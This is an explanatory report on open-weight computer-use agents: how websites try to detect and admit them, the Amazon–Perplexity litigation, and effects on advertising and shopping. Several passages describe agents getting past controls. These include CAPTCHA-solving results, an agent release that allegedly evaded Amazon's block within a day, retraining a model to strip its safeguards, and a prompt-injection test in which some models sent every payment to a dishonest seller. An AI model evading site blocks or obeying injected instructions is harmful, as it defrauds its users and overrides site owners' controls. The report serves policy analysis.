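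Compression can also lower a model's score. Moonshot AI distributes Kimi K3 at 4 bits, but Qwen lists no 4-bit score for Qwen3.8-27B. Smaller screenshots save memory but can lower the score too. In one *CUA-Lite* experiment, the trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 44.8% with full-size screenshots and 36.9% with smaller ones.

Speed depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token. Qwen3.8-27B uses all 27 billion, so a graphics card must read about 13.5 GB from memory for every token. A fast consumer card reads roughly 1,000 GB a second, so by this estimate the model's limit is about 74 tokens a second. Holo3 uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, so its limit is about nine times higher.

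Kimi K2.6 generated an average of 63,000 tokens per OSWorld 2.0 task. At 74 tokens a second, that would take 14 minutes, plus the time to process the screenshots. This is slow for someone watching the screen but fine for a job left running overnight.

The remaining software is free. Browser Use and OpenClaw are open-source agents that can supply the harness, and Zhou and colleagues have released harnesses for 14 families of models. Qwen trained Qwen3.8-Max to work in several harnesses, including OpenClaw. So a technically confident person can assemble a complete agent at home, though an ordinary user would probably wait for a packaged product.

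People without the hardware can rent it or pay a company to host the model. A host could see their requests and refuse them, much as a closed model's developer can, but the customer could move the same open-weight model to another host. Companies that want to stay within the law still have to follow the developer's licence, but the developer can't turn off copies already downloaded. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model, including to remove its safeguards.

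### Adoption and chip controls

American companies already use Chinese open-weight models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work. They called the trend a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

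These examples of general AI use show that large companies are willing to build on Chinese models, but not how many let such models operate a browser or a desktop.

Download counts suggest that a model's size limits who runs it. Hugging Face showed 978 downloads in the previous month for Qwen's 2.4-trillion-parameter model when its page was copied. But the count may cover only the first days after release, and a single download by a hosting company can serve thousands of customers.

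US export controls could slow the next Chinese models. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using such data centres abroad to reach chips they couldn't import. Unnamed sources told The Business Times (2026) that Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

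The average lag depends partly on how often new open models come out. Suppose each one is two months behind the best closed models at release, and closed models keep improving at a steady pace. If the next open model arrives six months later, the lag grows from two months to eight by then and averages five. If it arrives a year later, the lag grows to 14 months and averages eight.

The real effect would probably be smaller, because several developers release open models at different times. Small agents also need less computing power to train than a model the size of Kimi K3. The rule doesn't affect weights that people have already downloaded, so Qwen3.8-27B would remain available even if its successors came late.

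## How would websites recognise agents and decide which to admit?

A website owner who objects to an agent that a company hosts can complain to the company. No company controls an agent that someone runs at home on downloaded weights, so the owner has to recognise it from its visits or require something that it can't easily supply. Most current methods look for things that programs do badly, or do differently from people, and a good computer-use agent does fewer of those things.

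### How sites tell people from programs

A typical CAPTCHA asks the visitor to read distorted letters or pick out the squares that contain a bus. Programs can now do both at least as well as people. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) gave 1,400 people ten puzzles each. People read distorted text correctly between 50% and 84% of the time, while published programs got nearly all of it right in under a second. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) reported a program that could solve all the picture puzzles in a widely used Google system.

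Those programs were built for this task, and general agents did worse at first. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), which tested 20 kinds of puzzle, people solved 93.3% and the best agent solved 40.0%. That agent ran on OpenAI's o3, which did far worse on OSWorld than 2026 agents, so the result probably understates what current agents can do. Solving a puzzle still takes an agent some time and tokens, which hardly matters for one purchase but adds up over a million visits.

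Plesner and colleagues also found evidence that Google's system relied heavily on cookies and browsing history to decide who was human. The puzzle is often only one of several checks.

Sites also check the reputation of the visitor's network. Every request comes from an internet address, and sites distrust addresses that belong to data centres or have recently sent attacks. A hosted agent can fail this check because it browses from its company's servers. An agent on a private machine uses its owner's home connection, so blocking the address would block the whole household. Mobile networks and universities put many people behind one address, so blocking an agent there could also block strangers.

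Sites can also read the browser's version and screen size, look for signs of automation, and record typing rhythm and pointer movements. They can often detect simple bots because these request pages without opening a real browser. A computer-use agent can work in its user's ordinary browser, and when it does, most of these details are genuine.

An agent's behaviour may still differ from a person's, because it pauses while the model chooses each action and may click without first moving the pointer there. Anti-bot systems stopped some of the agents in the ClawBench tests on live websites for reasons like these. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) reports that several research groups are looking for "fingerprints" that identify AI browsing agents, and *FP-Agent* (2026) focuses on them. A fingerprint is most useful against a popular agent that thousands of people run unchanged. Anyone can modify an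 open-weight model and an open-source harness, so their fingerprints are less stable.

Finally, a site can look at the account's history, such as its age, past orders and complaints. An agent that logs in to its user's account has the same history as the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes distinguishing a browser agent's actions from its user's as "nearly impossible". Account history still helps a site guard against new accounts, and it can reveal bad behaviour by a person or a program.

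If agents become harder to recognise, owners can tighten their filters, but stricter filters block more people by mistake. Let $s$ be the share of visits that come from unwanted programs, $d$ the share of those that the filter blocks, and $f$ the share of human visits that it wrongly blocks. The share of blocked visits that come from people is

$$\frac{(1-s)f}{(1-s)f + sd}$$

Suppose 5% of visits to a website come from unwanted agents and the rest from humans, and the site's filter blocks 90% of the agent visits and 2% of the human ones. About 30% of the blocked visits are then human. If the agents improve until the filter blocks only half of their visits, that share rises to 43%. If the site's owner restores the 90% detection rate by letting the filter block 10% of human visits, the share is 68%.

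People who rely on assistive software are more likely than others to be wrongly blocked. A blind person with a screen reader navigates by keyboard, without the pointer movements a filter may expect, and can't solve a picture puzzle. An audio puzzle doesn't help someone who is also deaf. If a website owner removed the labels that make up the accessibility tree to confuse agents, the page would become useless to a screen reader, while an agent that works from screenshots would be barely affected.

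### The missing intermediary

A company that hosts an agent can keep logs, cut off customers, label the agent's traffic and limit how fast the agent works. A website owner can also negotiate with the company or sue it.

Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can shop for its user, in September 2026. Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking the agent on 20 September (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke Amazon's conditions of use.

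Those conditions require an agent to identify itself with a piece of text in its requests, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* (Deutscher, 2026). Amazon says that Muse doesn't do this, but could evidently recognise it well enough to block it. Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says that it keeps them in secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them, and that a second agent reviews sensitive actions such as purchases. Whether or not these assurances are convincing, Meta is an identifiable company that others can hold to them.

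An agent that runs on the user's own computer is harder to stop, even when a company is behind it. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity. Amazon's complaint alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon could still write to Perplexity's chief executive and later sue the company.

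If an open-weight agent runs on a private machine, a site has nobody comparable to contact. Alibaba can't see who is running Qwen3.8-27B or what they are doing with it. The maintainers of an open-source harness could add an identifying label, but any user could delete it. Any logs stay on the user's disk. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that copies of a model are cryptographically identical, so a site can't ban just the one that misbehaves.

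Some intermediaries remain. The user still needs an internet provider and, to buy anything, an account with the shop and a means of payment. The shop can close the account and the bank can refuse the payment, but either action affects only one customer, whereas Meta could change how every copy of Muse behaves with one update.

### Rules and signatures for agents that cooperate

The oldest way to give instructions to automated visitors is robots.txt, a text file in which a site lists the pages that named programs, or all programs, should not visit. According to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025), Amazon added two OpenAI programs to its file in November 2025: the crawler for OpenAI's search engine and ChatGPT-User, which fetches live pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question.

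The file works only if a program reads and obeys it. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that such rules are not legally binding and that bots can ignore them. The file does not reduce visitors' privacy, since it collects nothing about them. Its main disadvantage is that only the users of agents that obey it lose access. The format also dates from the time of crawlers that copy whole sites, and it is debatable whether an agent that opens one page at its user's request counts as one.

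A site that wants to admit some agents also needs to know that they are what they claim to be, because any program can call itself ChatGPT-User. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for proving such a claim. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is developing it. The draft uses digital signatures:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
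2. The agent signs each request with the private key and adds a header that shows where to find the public key.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature, which only a holder of the private key could have made.
4. The website then applies its own policy to that operator. It might let the agent read pages but not buy anything, or limit it to ten requests a minute.

Cloudflare, which protects and delivers many websites, already recognises agents that sign their requests. The signature proves only who holds the key. *Proof-of-Agentness* notes that an ordinary script could use an agent's authenticated identity, and a correctly signed agent can still behave badly. If it does, the site can tell which operator is responsible.

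Someone who runs an agent at home could create a key and sign correctly, but no site would recognise the key. If sites admit unknown keys, a banned user can return with a new one in seconds, but admitting only keys from established companies shuts out home users, however well their agents behave. The developer of a free agent can't solve this by including one key in the download, because anyone could extract the key and use it for something else.

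A *DRAFT Charter* for the working group anticipated part of this problem, warning against new "choke points" around the identity of automated visitors and against barriers to newcomers. It also planned for the main specification to go forward for approval in April 2026, but the group was still discussing a draft at its July meeting. The agenda for that meeting (IETF, 2026) also gave 40 minutes to a proposal for anonymous bot authentication. Cryptography can let an agent prove that it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is, but somebody still has to decide who gets approved.

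A signature can also reduce privacy. If each user has a separate key, websites can combine their records to link one person's visits across the web. Giving all of a company's users the same key avoids this, but then a site can't tell which user is causing trouble. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a signed token that ties the agent to its user's existing credentials, so that a newspaper could recognise a subscriber's agent without learning the subscriber's identity.

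Signatures also can't stop an unsigned agent that looks like a person from being treated as one, however good the cryptography. A site can prevent this only by giving all unsigned visitors worse service, including people with ordinary browsers. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* foresees a "two-tiered web" in which trusted agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions. If sites can't tell anonymous agents from people, some people will face those restrictions too.

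### Proof of a person, logins and payment

A site can require evidence that each account belongs to a real person instead of trying to recognise agents. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that provides this evidence without revealing who the person is. An issuer, such as a government office, confirms that each applicant is a real person who has not already enrolled, then gives them one credential. When a website asks for proof, the person's device shows that it holds a valid credential and supplies a pseudonym that is different for every site. Websites can't use the pseudonyms to track a person across sites, even if they cooperate with one another or with the issuer.

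The site can then allow one account per person, and someone it has banned can't simply open another. The credential doesn't show that a person is doing the clicking, because its holder can let an agent use it. Adler and colleagues count this as a possible benefit, since an agent could show that it acts for a real person. A site that relies on these credentials would have to accept that programs operate some of its accounts.

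Most of the difficulties are in enrolment. People without identity documents or a suitable device could lose access to whatever requires the credential, and people can sell theirs or have it stolen. An issuer could also refuse someone unfairly. Adler and colleagues therefore favour having several issuers, but a person who enrols with three of them may be able to get three credentials. A site has to choose which issuers to accept, and each one it adds loosens the limit.

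Logins are simpler and already common. A login shows that the visitor controls an account, and the user's agent can log in just as the user does. But the site gets a record it can use to set limits and punish abuse. The drawback is that people can no longer read anonymously, which matters for someone looking up an illness or a divorce lawyer.

Websites could charge visitors for each page. At one cent per page, a person who reads 20 pages pays 20 cents, and the operator of a program that copies a million pages pays $10,000. The website doesn't need to know whether a visitor is human or honest, but even small charges exclude people who have no card, and payment records usually identify the payer.

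| Measure | Does it work on an agent that won't cooperate? | Cost in privacy | Who may lose access |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | No | None | Users of agents that obey it |
| Web Bot Auth | Only if unsigned visitors get worse service | Sites may be able to link visits made with the same key | People who run their own agents |
| Personhood credentials | Yes, but the holder can lend one to an agent | Low if the pseudonyms work as designed | People without documents or a suitable device |
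| Logins | Yes, but the agent can use its user's login | The site can record what each user does | People who can't or won't open an account |
| Payment | Yes | Payment records | People without a card or spare money |

The last three measures are easier than a CAPTCHA for someone with a disability who uses an agent to shop, if the enrolment and payment pages are accessible. They check who is responsible for the visit and don't require the visitor to move or see like most other people.

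### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart. Perplexity's Comet browser has an agent, called the Assistant, that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and buy them. The Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next.

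Amazon (2025) had set out its objections in a letter a few days earlier. It wrote that Perplexity was deliberately hiding the agent and so interfering with Amazon's efforts to manage security risks. It also objected that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details but disclaimed responsibility for keeping them safe. Amazon added that customers who used the agent lost useful options, such as adding a product to a delivery already on its way. In a statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon called Perplexity's conduct trespass, even if it "involves code rather than a lockpick".

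Perplexity called the legal threats bullying and a danger to user choice. It also said Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' Amazon accounts while Amazon's lawsuit continued. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company lost after it kept using Facebook accounts with their owners' permission but against Facebook's wishes. On this view, a customer's consent isn't enough if Amazon refuses.

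On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the decision as the first by a federal appeals court on AI agents under the anti-hacking law. The law applies to whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person", and that the customer accesses Amazon with its help. Perplexity's servers exchange messages only with the customer's computer. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that in *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had sent messages through Facebook directly.

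The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of ordinary people who use agents, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, since much of it was a claim that the agent might not choose the best product or price. *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (MediaPost, 2026) quotes them as writing that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

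The ruling concerns only whether Amazon was likely to win under two anti-hacking laws. The judges left open claims based on contract or other civil wrongs, and said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. Cooley notes that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose company connects to the website directly.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the lower court, although Deutscher describes it as dismissed. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges about its servers. The ruling assumed that those servers did not connect to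 Amazon directly, so evidence that they did would weaken it.

The court's reasoning gives the most protection to companies whose agents work through the user's own computer. Muse may be in a weaker position, because Meta runs each copy in a virtual machine on its own infrastructure. If Muse also browses from there, Meta's computers connect to Amazon. When an open-weight agent runs on a private machine, the model's developer doesn't even send it instructions, so the user is the obvious person to hold responsible.

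Amazon could sue such users for breaking its terms, but closing their accounts is more realistic, because suing customers one at a time would cost far more than most of these disputes are worth. The makers of the software may also be at legal risk. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, recalls that Ticketmaster won a case in 2007 against a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up seats. As he understands it, that company kept helping its customers after handing over the software, such as by passing on their purchase requests. A developer that only publishes weights gives no such help, so its situation is less comparable to that case.

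### Should an agent have its user's rights?

Web engineers have long called a browser a "user agent", because it acts for the person who uses it. Once a site has sent a page to someone's computer, that person can enlarge the text, translate it or have a screen reader speak it without asking the site's permission. Supporters of the user's-agent view argue that an AI agent is another tool of the same kind, so a customer who may log in, read reviews and buy a kettle may use software to do it.

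The argument is particularly strong for people who can't easily use a site themselves. Someone with a severe tremor may need an agent to get through a checkout page, and a general ban on agents would take away access that other customers have. Letting customers choose their own software also protects competition, because a shop that made the choice for them could allow only its own assistant.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and three other organisations supported Perplexity in a joint brief (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026). They explained that the browser on the customer's computer requests the page from Amazon, and that the Assistant works on what the browser has already displayed. The appeals court found that account consistent with both sides' descriptions (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). In a second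 brief, civil liberties groups warned that Amazon's interpretation would also discourage journalists and researchers who use automated tools to study websites in the public interest (summarised in Knight First Amendment Institute, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, 2026).

Amazon replies that an agent brings another business into the store. It compares Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part, and objects to an "undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts". This is a reasonable worry about an agent that sends screenshots of a customer's orders to its developer. It has little force against an open-weight model that runs entirely on the customer's computer, because no other company sees the account. Amazon also has nobody to complain to about such a model.

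Scale is a more serious objection to giving an agent the same rights as its user. Many websites offer free services on the assumption that people have limited time and patience. A restaurant can let anyone hold a table without a deposit because few people would hold tables at 20 restaurants and decide at the last minute. With an agent, a user could do this with a one-sentence request. The restaurant can still limit each customer to two open bookings or ask for a deposit, whether a person or an agent makes the booking. Such limits are fairer than trying to detect agents, but they work only where a site can tell one customer from another. The argument for equal rights is therefore weaker for large numbers of anonymous visits.

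Goldman sees no easy answer. He writes that website owners need legal backing to fend off attacks, but that they will also claim more power than they need. If every site could turn its preferences into binding terms, people might have to check their legal position before an ordinary visit.

An agent could have the same rights as its user and still have to identify itself. At present, it is risky for an agent to do so because declared agents are the easiest to block. Developers and home users will have little reason to sign their requests unless signing gets them admitted. A rule that let websites limit what agents do, but not exclude them merely for being agents, would give developers and users a reason to sign. The August ruling created no such rule, and Amazon notified Muse users that the presence of an unauthorised agent was sufficient grounds for a block.

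## What would happen to advertising, shopping and publishing if agents did the browsing?

In October 2026, Muse, the Meta assistant that Amazon had blocked the month before, sent 59% of the agent requests that HUMAN Security counted on its customers' websites. Meta and OpenAI together sent 89%, and 85% of all agent requests went to product and search pages, according to *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026). So far, people seem to use these agents mainly to look at things they might buy. If agents also did most other browsing, many websites would lose the human attention they depend on.

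### How much traffic comes from agents?

Most AI programs that visit websites aren't agents. Training crawlers copy pages in bulk to train models, and search crawlers index pages so that an AI system can answer questions about them later. An agent visits because a user has just asked for something. Cloudflare, which sells tools for controlling bots, lets site owners block each of these three types separately (*New options to manage AI traffic*, 2026).

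Headlines often lump agents together with other bots. In June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive announced that bots were making 57.6% of web requests, according to IBM's *The web's top user?*. In Cloudflare's article *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear call this a threshold for "agent traffic", but the figure covers every automated visitor, including Google's crawler.

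It also counts only requests for HTML pages, the files that hold a page's text and structure. When Cloudflare counts all requests, bots' share for July to September is 35.49%, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). Bots' share is higher when only HTML requests are counted because a person's browser loads many images and scripts with each page, while a crawler may take only the text.

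Cloudflare's data also give a rough upper limit on the share of requests made by visible assistants. According to TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), AI assistants made 3.35% of the requests from verified bots, whose operators Cloudflare has confirmed. All bots, verified or not, made 35.49% of requests, so these assistants made at most $0.0335 \times 0.3549 \approx 1.2\%$ of all requests. Many of those requests probably fetched a single page for a chatbot and involved no clicking or typing.

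HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots and fraud, counts agents that navigate pages and fill in forms separately from programs that only read them. *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (HUMAN Security, 2026) reports that these agents made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic on the company's customers' sites in December 2025, while training crawlers made up 74%. Agent traffic had grown by 7,851%, or about 80-fold, in a year. Fortune (2026) cites this as a sign of a "massive" surge, but HUMAN Security notes that the growth began from a very low base.

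Some other figures are too unclear to use. DataDome (2026), which also sells bot protection, counted 17.7 billion "AI agent" requests from April to June, 45% more than in the previous quarter. That count apparently includes crawlers. Akamai's *Commerce Becomes the Epicenter for AI Bot Attacks and Agentic Fraud* (2026) puts AI bots at 47.9% of traffic to commerce sites in December 2025. A month earlier, Akamai (2025) had put them at nearly 1% of all bot traffic on its network. The two Akamai figures are hard to reconcile, unless the 47.9% is actually the share of AI bot traffic that goes to commerce sites.

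All these companies gain customers when site owners worry about bots, but their counts can still be too low. TollBit helps publishers charge AI firms, and its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that AI browsers appear in a site's logs as ordinary Chrome. HUMAN Security identifies operators by the names that programs declare and the infrastructure they use. An open-weight agent running in its owner's own browser may reveal neither, so the 89% for Meta and OpenAI covers only agents that HUMAN Security could recognise.

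### What a page loses when an agent reads it

A recipe site offers its recipes for free and earns money from the advertisements beside them. A shop earns extra when a customer who came for a kettle notices a toaster and buys that too. Galilee, Papper and Galloni point out in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that an agent doesn't look at a site's pictures or click its advertisements. When an agent takes the list of ingredients from a recipe site, the site pays to serve the page but earns nothing from the visit.

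Suppose a recipe site has 100,000 page views a month. Each view by a person earns 2 cents from advertising, and writing and hosting cost $1,500 a month. Suppose also that each view by an agent replaces one by a person, earns the site nothing and leaves its costs unchanged.

| Page views by agents | Advertising revenue | Left after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2,000 | $500 |
| 10% | $1,800 | $300 |
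| 25% | $1,500 | $0 |
| 50% | $1,000 | −$500 |

The site starts losing money when agents make more than 25% of its page views, the same percentage as its original profit margin. A site with a 5% margin would start losing money above 5%.

In practice, agents won't replace page views one for one, so a site's owner can't work out the lost advertising revenue from agents' share of traffic. Suppose a site has 100,000 human page views. If agents take over a tenth of them but open five pages for each one a person would have opened, they account for 50,000 of 140,000 page views, or 36%, while revenue falls by only 10%. Agents may also go straight to the answer. If they take over half of the human views and open one page where a person would have opened five, they account for only 17% of page views, but revenue falls by half.

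Some agents do load the advertisements, as TollBit found with AI browsers. At first, advertisers pay the site for these views even though no person saw the advertisements. Once advertisers notice, they will probably pay less for every view on sites where they can't tell agents from people. If a fifth of the views are worthless and advertisers cut their price by a fifth, the recipe site earns $1,600, the same as if those agents had loaded no advertisements.

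Shops have less to lose, because an agent that buys a kettle still pays for it. Suppose a shop makes $4 on each order and an average of $1 more from impulse purchases and paid product placement. If agents placed every order and the extra dollar disappeared, the shop would need 25% more orders to earn the same. Only 2.3% of the agent activity HUMAN Security saw in 2025 was on checkout pages, though the company calls agents a "high-converting new channel". That share doesn't measure how many visits led to a sale, since people may use an agent to compare products and then buy in person.

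Human visits to websites are already falling. The research company SparkToro estimates that visits to the top million sites have fallen by 12.2% since 2022, or 29.2% per user (Rijo, 2026, *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users*). The cause is disputed, and possible explanations include apps, AI answers and unusually high traffic during the pandemic.

Browser agents are probably too few to explain much of that fall. Search engines and chatbots can answer questions from pages they have already indexed, so a publisher can lose visits even if it blocks every agent. Weiss and colleagues say that about 88% of referrals to websites come from Google, which increasingly answers questions on its own pages.

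### What agents choose when they shop

Advertising could survive in another form if sellers can influence an agent's choice. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested this in a simulated shop. Models received a vague request for a good product in some category, while each product's position, price, ratings and labels varied at random. Randomizing these features made it possible to measure their effect on what the models bought.

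All the models favoured the top row of the page, though they preferred different columns. They were less likely to buy a product labelled as sponsored and more likely to buy one that the shop endorsed. A second AI system could substantially increase a product's sales by making small changes to its description to suit the buying agents.

The position effect remained even when the agents received the products as data, with no page to look at, and the instruction told them to ignore position. The study estimated it with a conditional logit model, in which the chance of choosing product $j$ is

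$$P_j = \frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_i e^{u_i}}$$

Here $u_j$ adds up the effects of the product's price, rating, position and other features. First position added 1.947 to $u_j$ for a Claude model and 0.743 for a GPT model, which multiplies a product's odds against one in the baseline position by about 7.0 and 2.1. If eight products were identical and the other seven positions had equal effects, the Claude model would choose the first product about 50% of the time and the GPT model about 23%. Without a position effect, both would choose it 12.5% of the time.

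Telling the models to put price first made them much more sensitive to price and further weakened the position effect. A seller therefore has less influence over what the agent buys when a user asks for "the cheapest kettle with at least four stars" than when the user asks for "a good kettle".

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) put AI agents on both sides of a market. Customers' agents searched for businesses, negotiated with the businesses' agents and paid. With ideal search results, the best models got customers close to the greatest possible benefit, but they did much worse as the number of options grew. Every model tended to accept the first offer it received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer, so businesses in such a market would gain more by investing in speed than in quality.

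The experiment also tested the customers' resistance to persuasion, fake credentials and prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model reads). Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all these attacks. Under prompt injection, GPT-4o and the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B sent all their payments to the dishonest business. A user could therefore lose more money by using a small free model than a subscription to a better one would cost.

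All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to today's agents. Higher OSWorld scores don't show that the biases have gone, because OSWorld's checkers can't detect a preference for the first acceptable product.

One agent's preferences can also affect a whole market, because every copy of Muse may favour the same products, while human shoppers have different habits. Meta, which develops Muse, earns most of its money from advertising. If Muse chose between shops, Meta could charge for placement that the shops sell today. The developer of an open-weight agent can't sell placement in copies that people have already downloaded, although it could have trained a preference into the model beforehand.

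### Charging agents for access

Charging for each page could replace some of the lost advertising revenue and discourage mass copying. In one proposed method, x402, the agent requests a page and the server answers with a price, using a long-unused web code that means "payment required". The agent's wallet authorises the payment, the agent repeats the request with proof, and the server sends the page. The user sets a budget once and doesn't have to approve each payment of a fraction of a cent.

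The recipe site would need 2 cents for each human view it lost. If an agent opened five pages where a person would have opened one, 0.4 cents a page would be enough. Galilee and colleagues suggest that a recipe site could support itself on a fraction of a cent per visit, and that a local newspaper could sell single articles without a subscription. They work for Cloudflare, which sells a service for collecting such payments.

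The calculation assumes that every agent pays and that prices don't reduce the number of visits. An agent that appears as Chrome gets the page free unless the site also charges people. Many recipes are close substitutes, so an agent told to save money will go to a free one. A newspaper with a story that nobody else has is in a better position to charge. An agent that keeps reopening the same page by mistake would pay each time.

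Larger publishers can negotiate with AI companies instead. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements since 2023, but consider them "unlikely to fully replace lost referral, advertising, and affiliate revenue". The agreements are also with companies that collect content, so they bring in nothing when someone at home sends an open-weight agent to read an article.

Buying goods needs different safeguards, because the agent has to pay without putting the user's card at risk. In September 2025 OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets an agent give a shop a payment token that works only there and only up to a set amount, so the agent never needs the card number. In the same month Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, which adds a signed record of what the user authorised. That record could help settle a dispute over whether the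 user or the agent chose the wrong flight.

A shop may also want evidence that an unfamiliar agent acts for a real customer. Galilee and colleagues describe Private Access Control Tokens, a plan that Cloudflare announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A site where someone has bought something before gives that person's agent an anonymous token, which the agent shows to other sites. This could help home users, whose agents could gain entry without a signature from a well-known company. People with no history on a participating site would not have a token.

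### Interfaces made for agents

Site owners can also make their pages easier for agents to use. Markdown for Agents, another Cloudflare product, sends a plain-text version without the code that controls the page's appearance, so the model has fewer tokens to read. WebMCP, a proposed standard, lets a page list the actions it supports. To add an item to an online to-do list today, an agent has to find the right box, type the item, guess which button means "Add" and click it. With WebMCP, the page declares an "add-todo" action that takes a line of text, and the agent calls it. The action runs inside the page, so the user stays logged in.

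Agents could use such interfaces for much of the work they now do by reading screens. Artificial Analysis's office tasks cost between a third and a half as much with code tools as with a browser. A declared action on a website should bring a similar saving, but only for tasks the site's owner has provided for.

A site's owner may have commercial reasons to leave out some of the actions it could offer agents. A shop that sells product placement might let agents place orders but not sort its whole catalogue by price. A gym might let them sign a user up but not cancel the membership. An agent that can use the ordinary page can get around these gaps for the user, which makes it harder for the owner to profit from them.

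Coverage could grow quickly if the companies behind website software added such actions by default. TechnologyChecker examined 29.9 million live business domains in October 2026 and detected WordPress on about 10 million and Shopify on another 2.4 million, together about 40% of the total. But many of these sites have unusual additions, and older government or hospital systems may never get an agent interface.

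Benchmarks that allow only screenshots would then test how well an agent handles sites without declared actions, and would be a weaker guide to how it handles an ordinary purchase. A more useful test would include sites with and without declared actions, let the agent choose between the action and the page where both are available, and report time and cost along with success.

Better interfaces would prevent most missed clicks and misread screens, but not every failure. The agents in OSWorld 2.0 had more trouble keeping track of requirements and late changes, and an agent that forgets the user's budget can overspend just as easily through a declared action. The position effect in the shopping experiment also appeared when the agents got clean product data.

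### What users could gain

The attention that websites would lose is also time that people would get back. An agent can compare more shops than most people have patience for. Suppose shops' prices for the same coffee machine are spread evenly between $80 and $100. The lowest of $n$ randomly chosen prices averages

$$80 + \frac{20}{n+1}$$

dollars. Someone who checks two shops pays an average of $86.67, and an agent that checks nine pays $82.00. If each of the seven extra visits cost 11 cents, about what Gemini 3.8 Flash cost per OSWorld task, the agent would save its user $3.90. If many customers did this, expensive shops would have to lower their prices, and even people without agents would pay less.

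The saving depends on the agent comparing all nine prices. An agent that accepts the first offer pays $90 on average, more than the person who checked two shops. The comparison also burdens sellers, because eight of the nine shops serve an agent that buys nothing.

Agents could do more than save a few dollars for people who find websites hard to use. A blind customer could ask for a kettle with an automatic lid and large raised markings instead of going through hundreds of listings with a screen reader. Declared actions may also help, since assistive software and AI models can both use a name such as "add to basket".

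Agents could also make it easier to leave a company. Many people stay with an insurer or energy supplier because finding a better offer and filling in the forms takes an evening. An agent could do this every year. A ten-screen cancellation process would also keep fewer customers, provided the agent could complete it.

Users may find it harder to leave the agent itself if it holds their logins, purchase history and preferences. Galilee and colleagues warn that the web would remain a "walled garden" if too few agents dominated it, whatever websites did to stay open. HUMAN Security's October figures suggest a trend towards such dominance. People who run an open-weight agent can keep their data on their own computers and switch models without losing it.

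## Which abuses would become cheaper, and what would still limit them?

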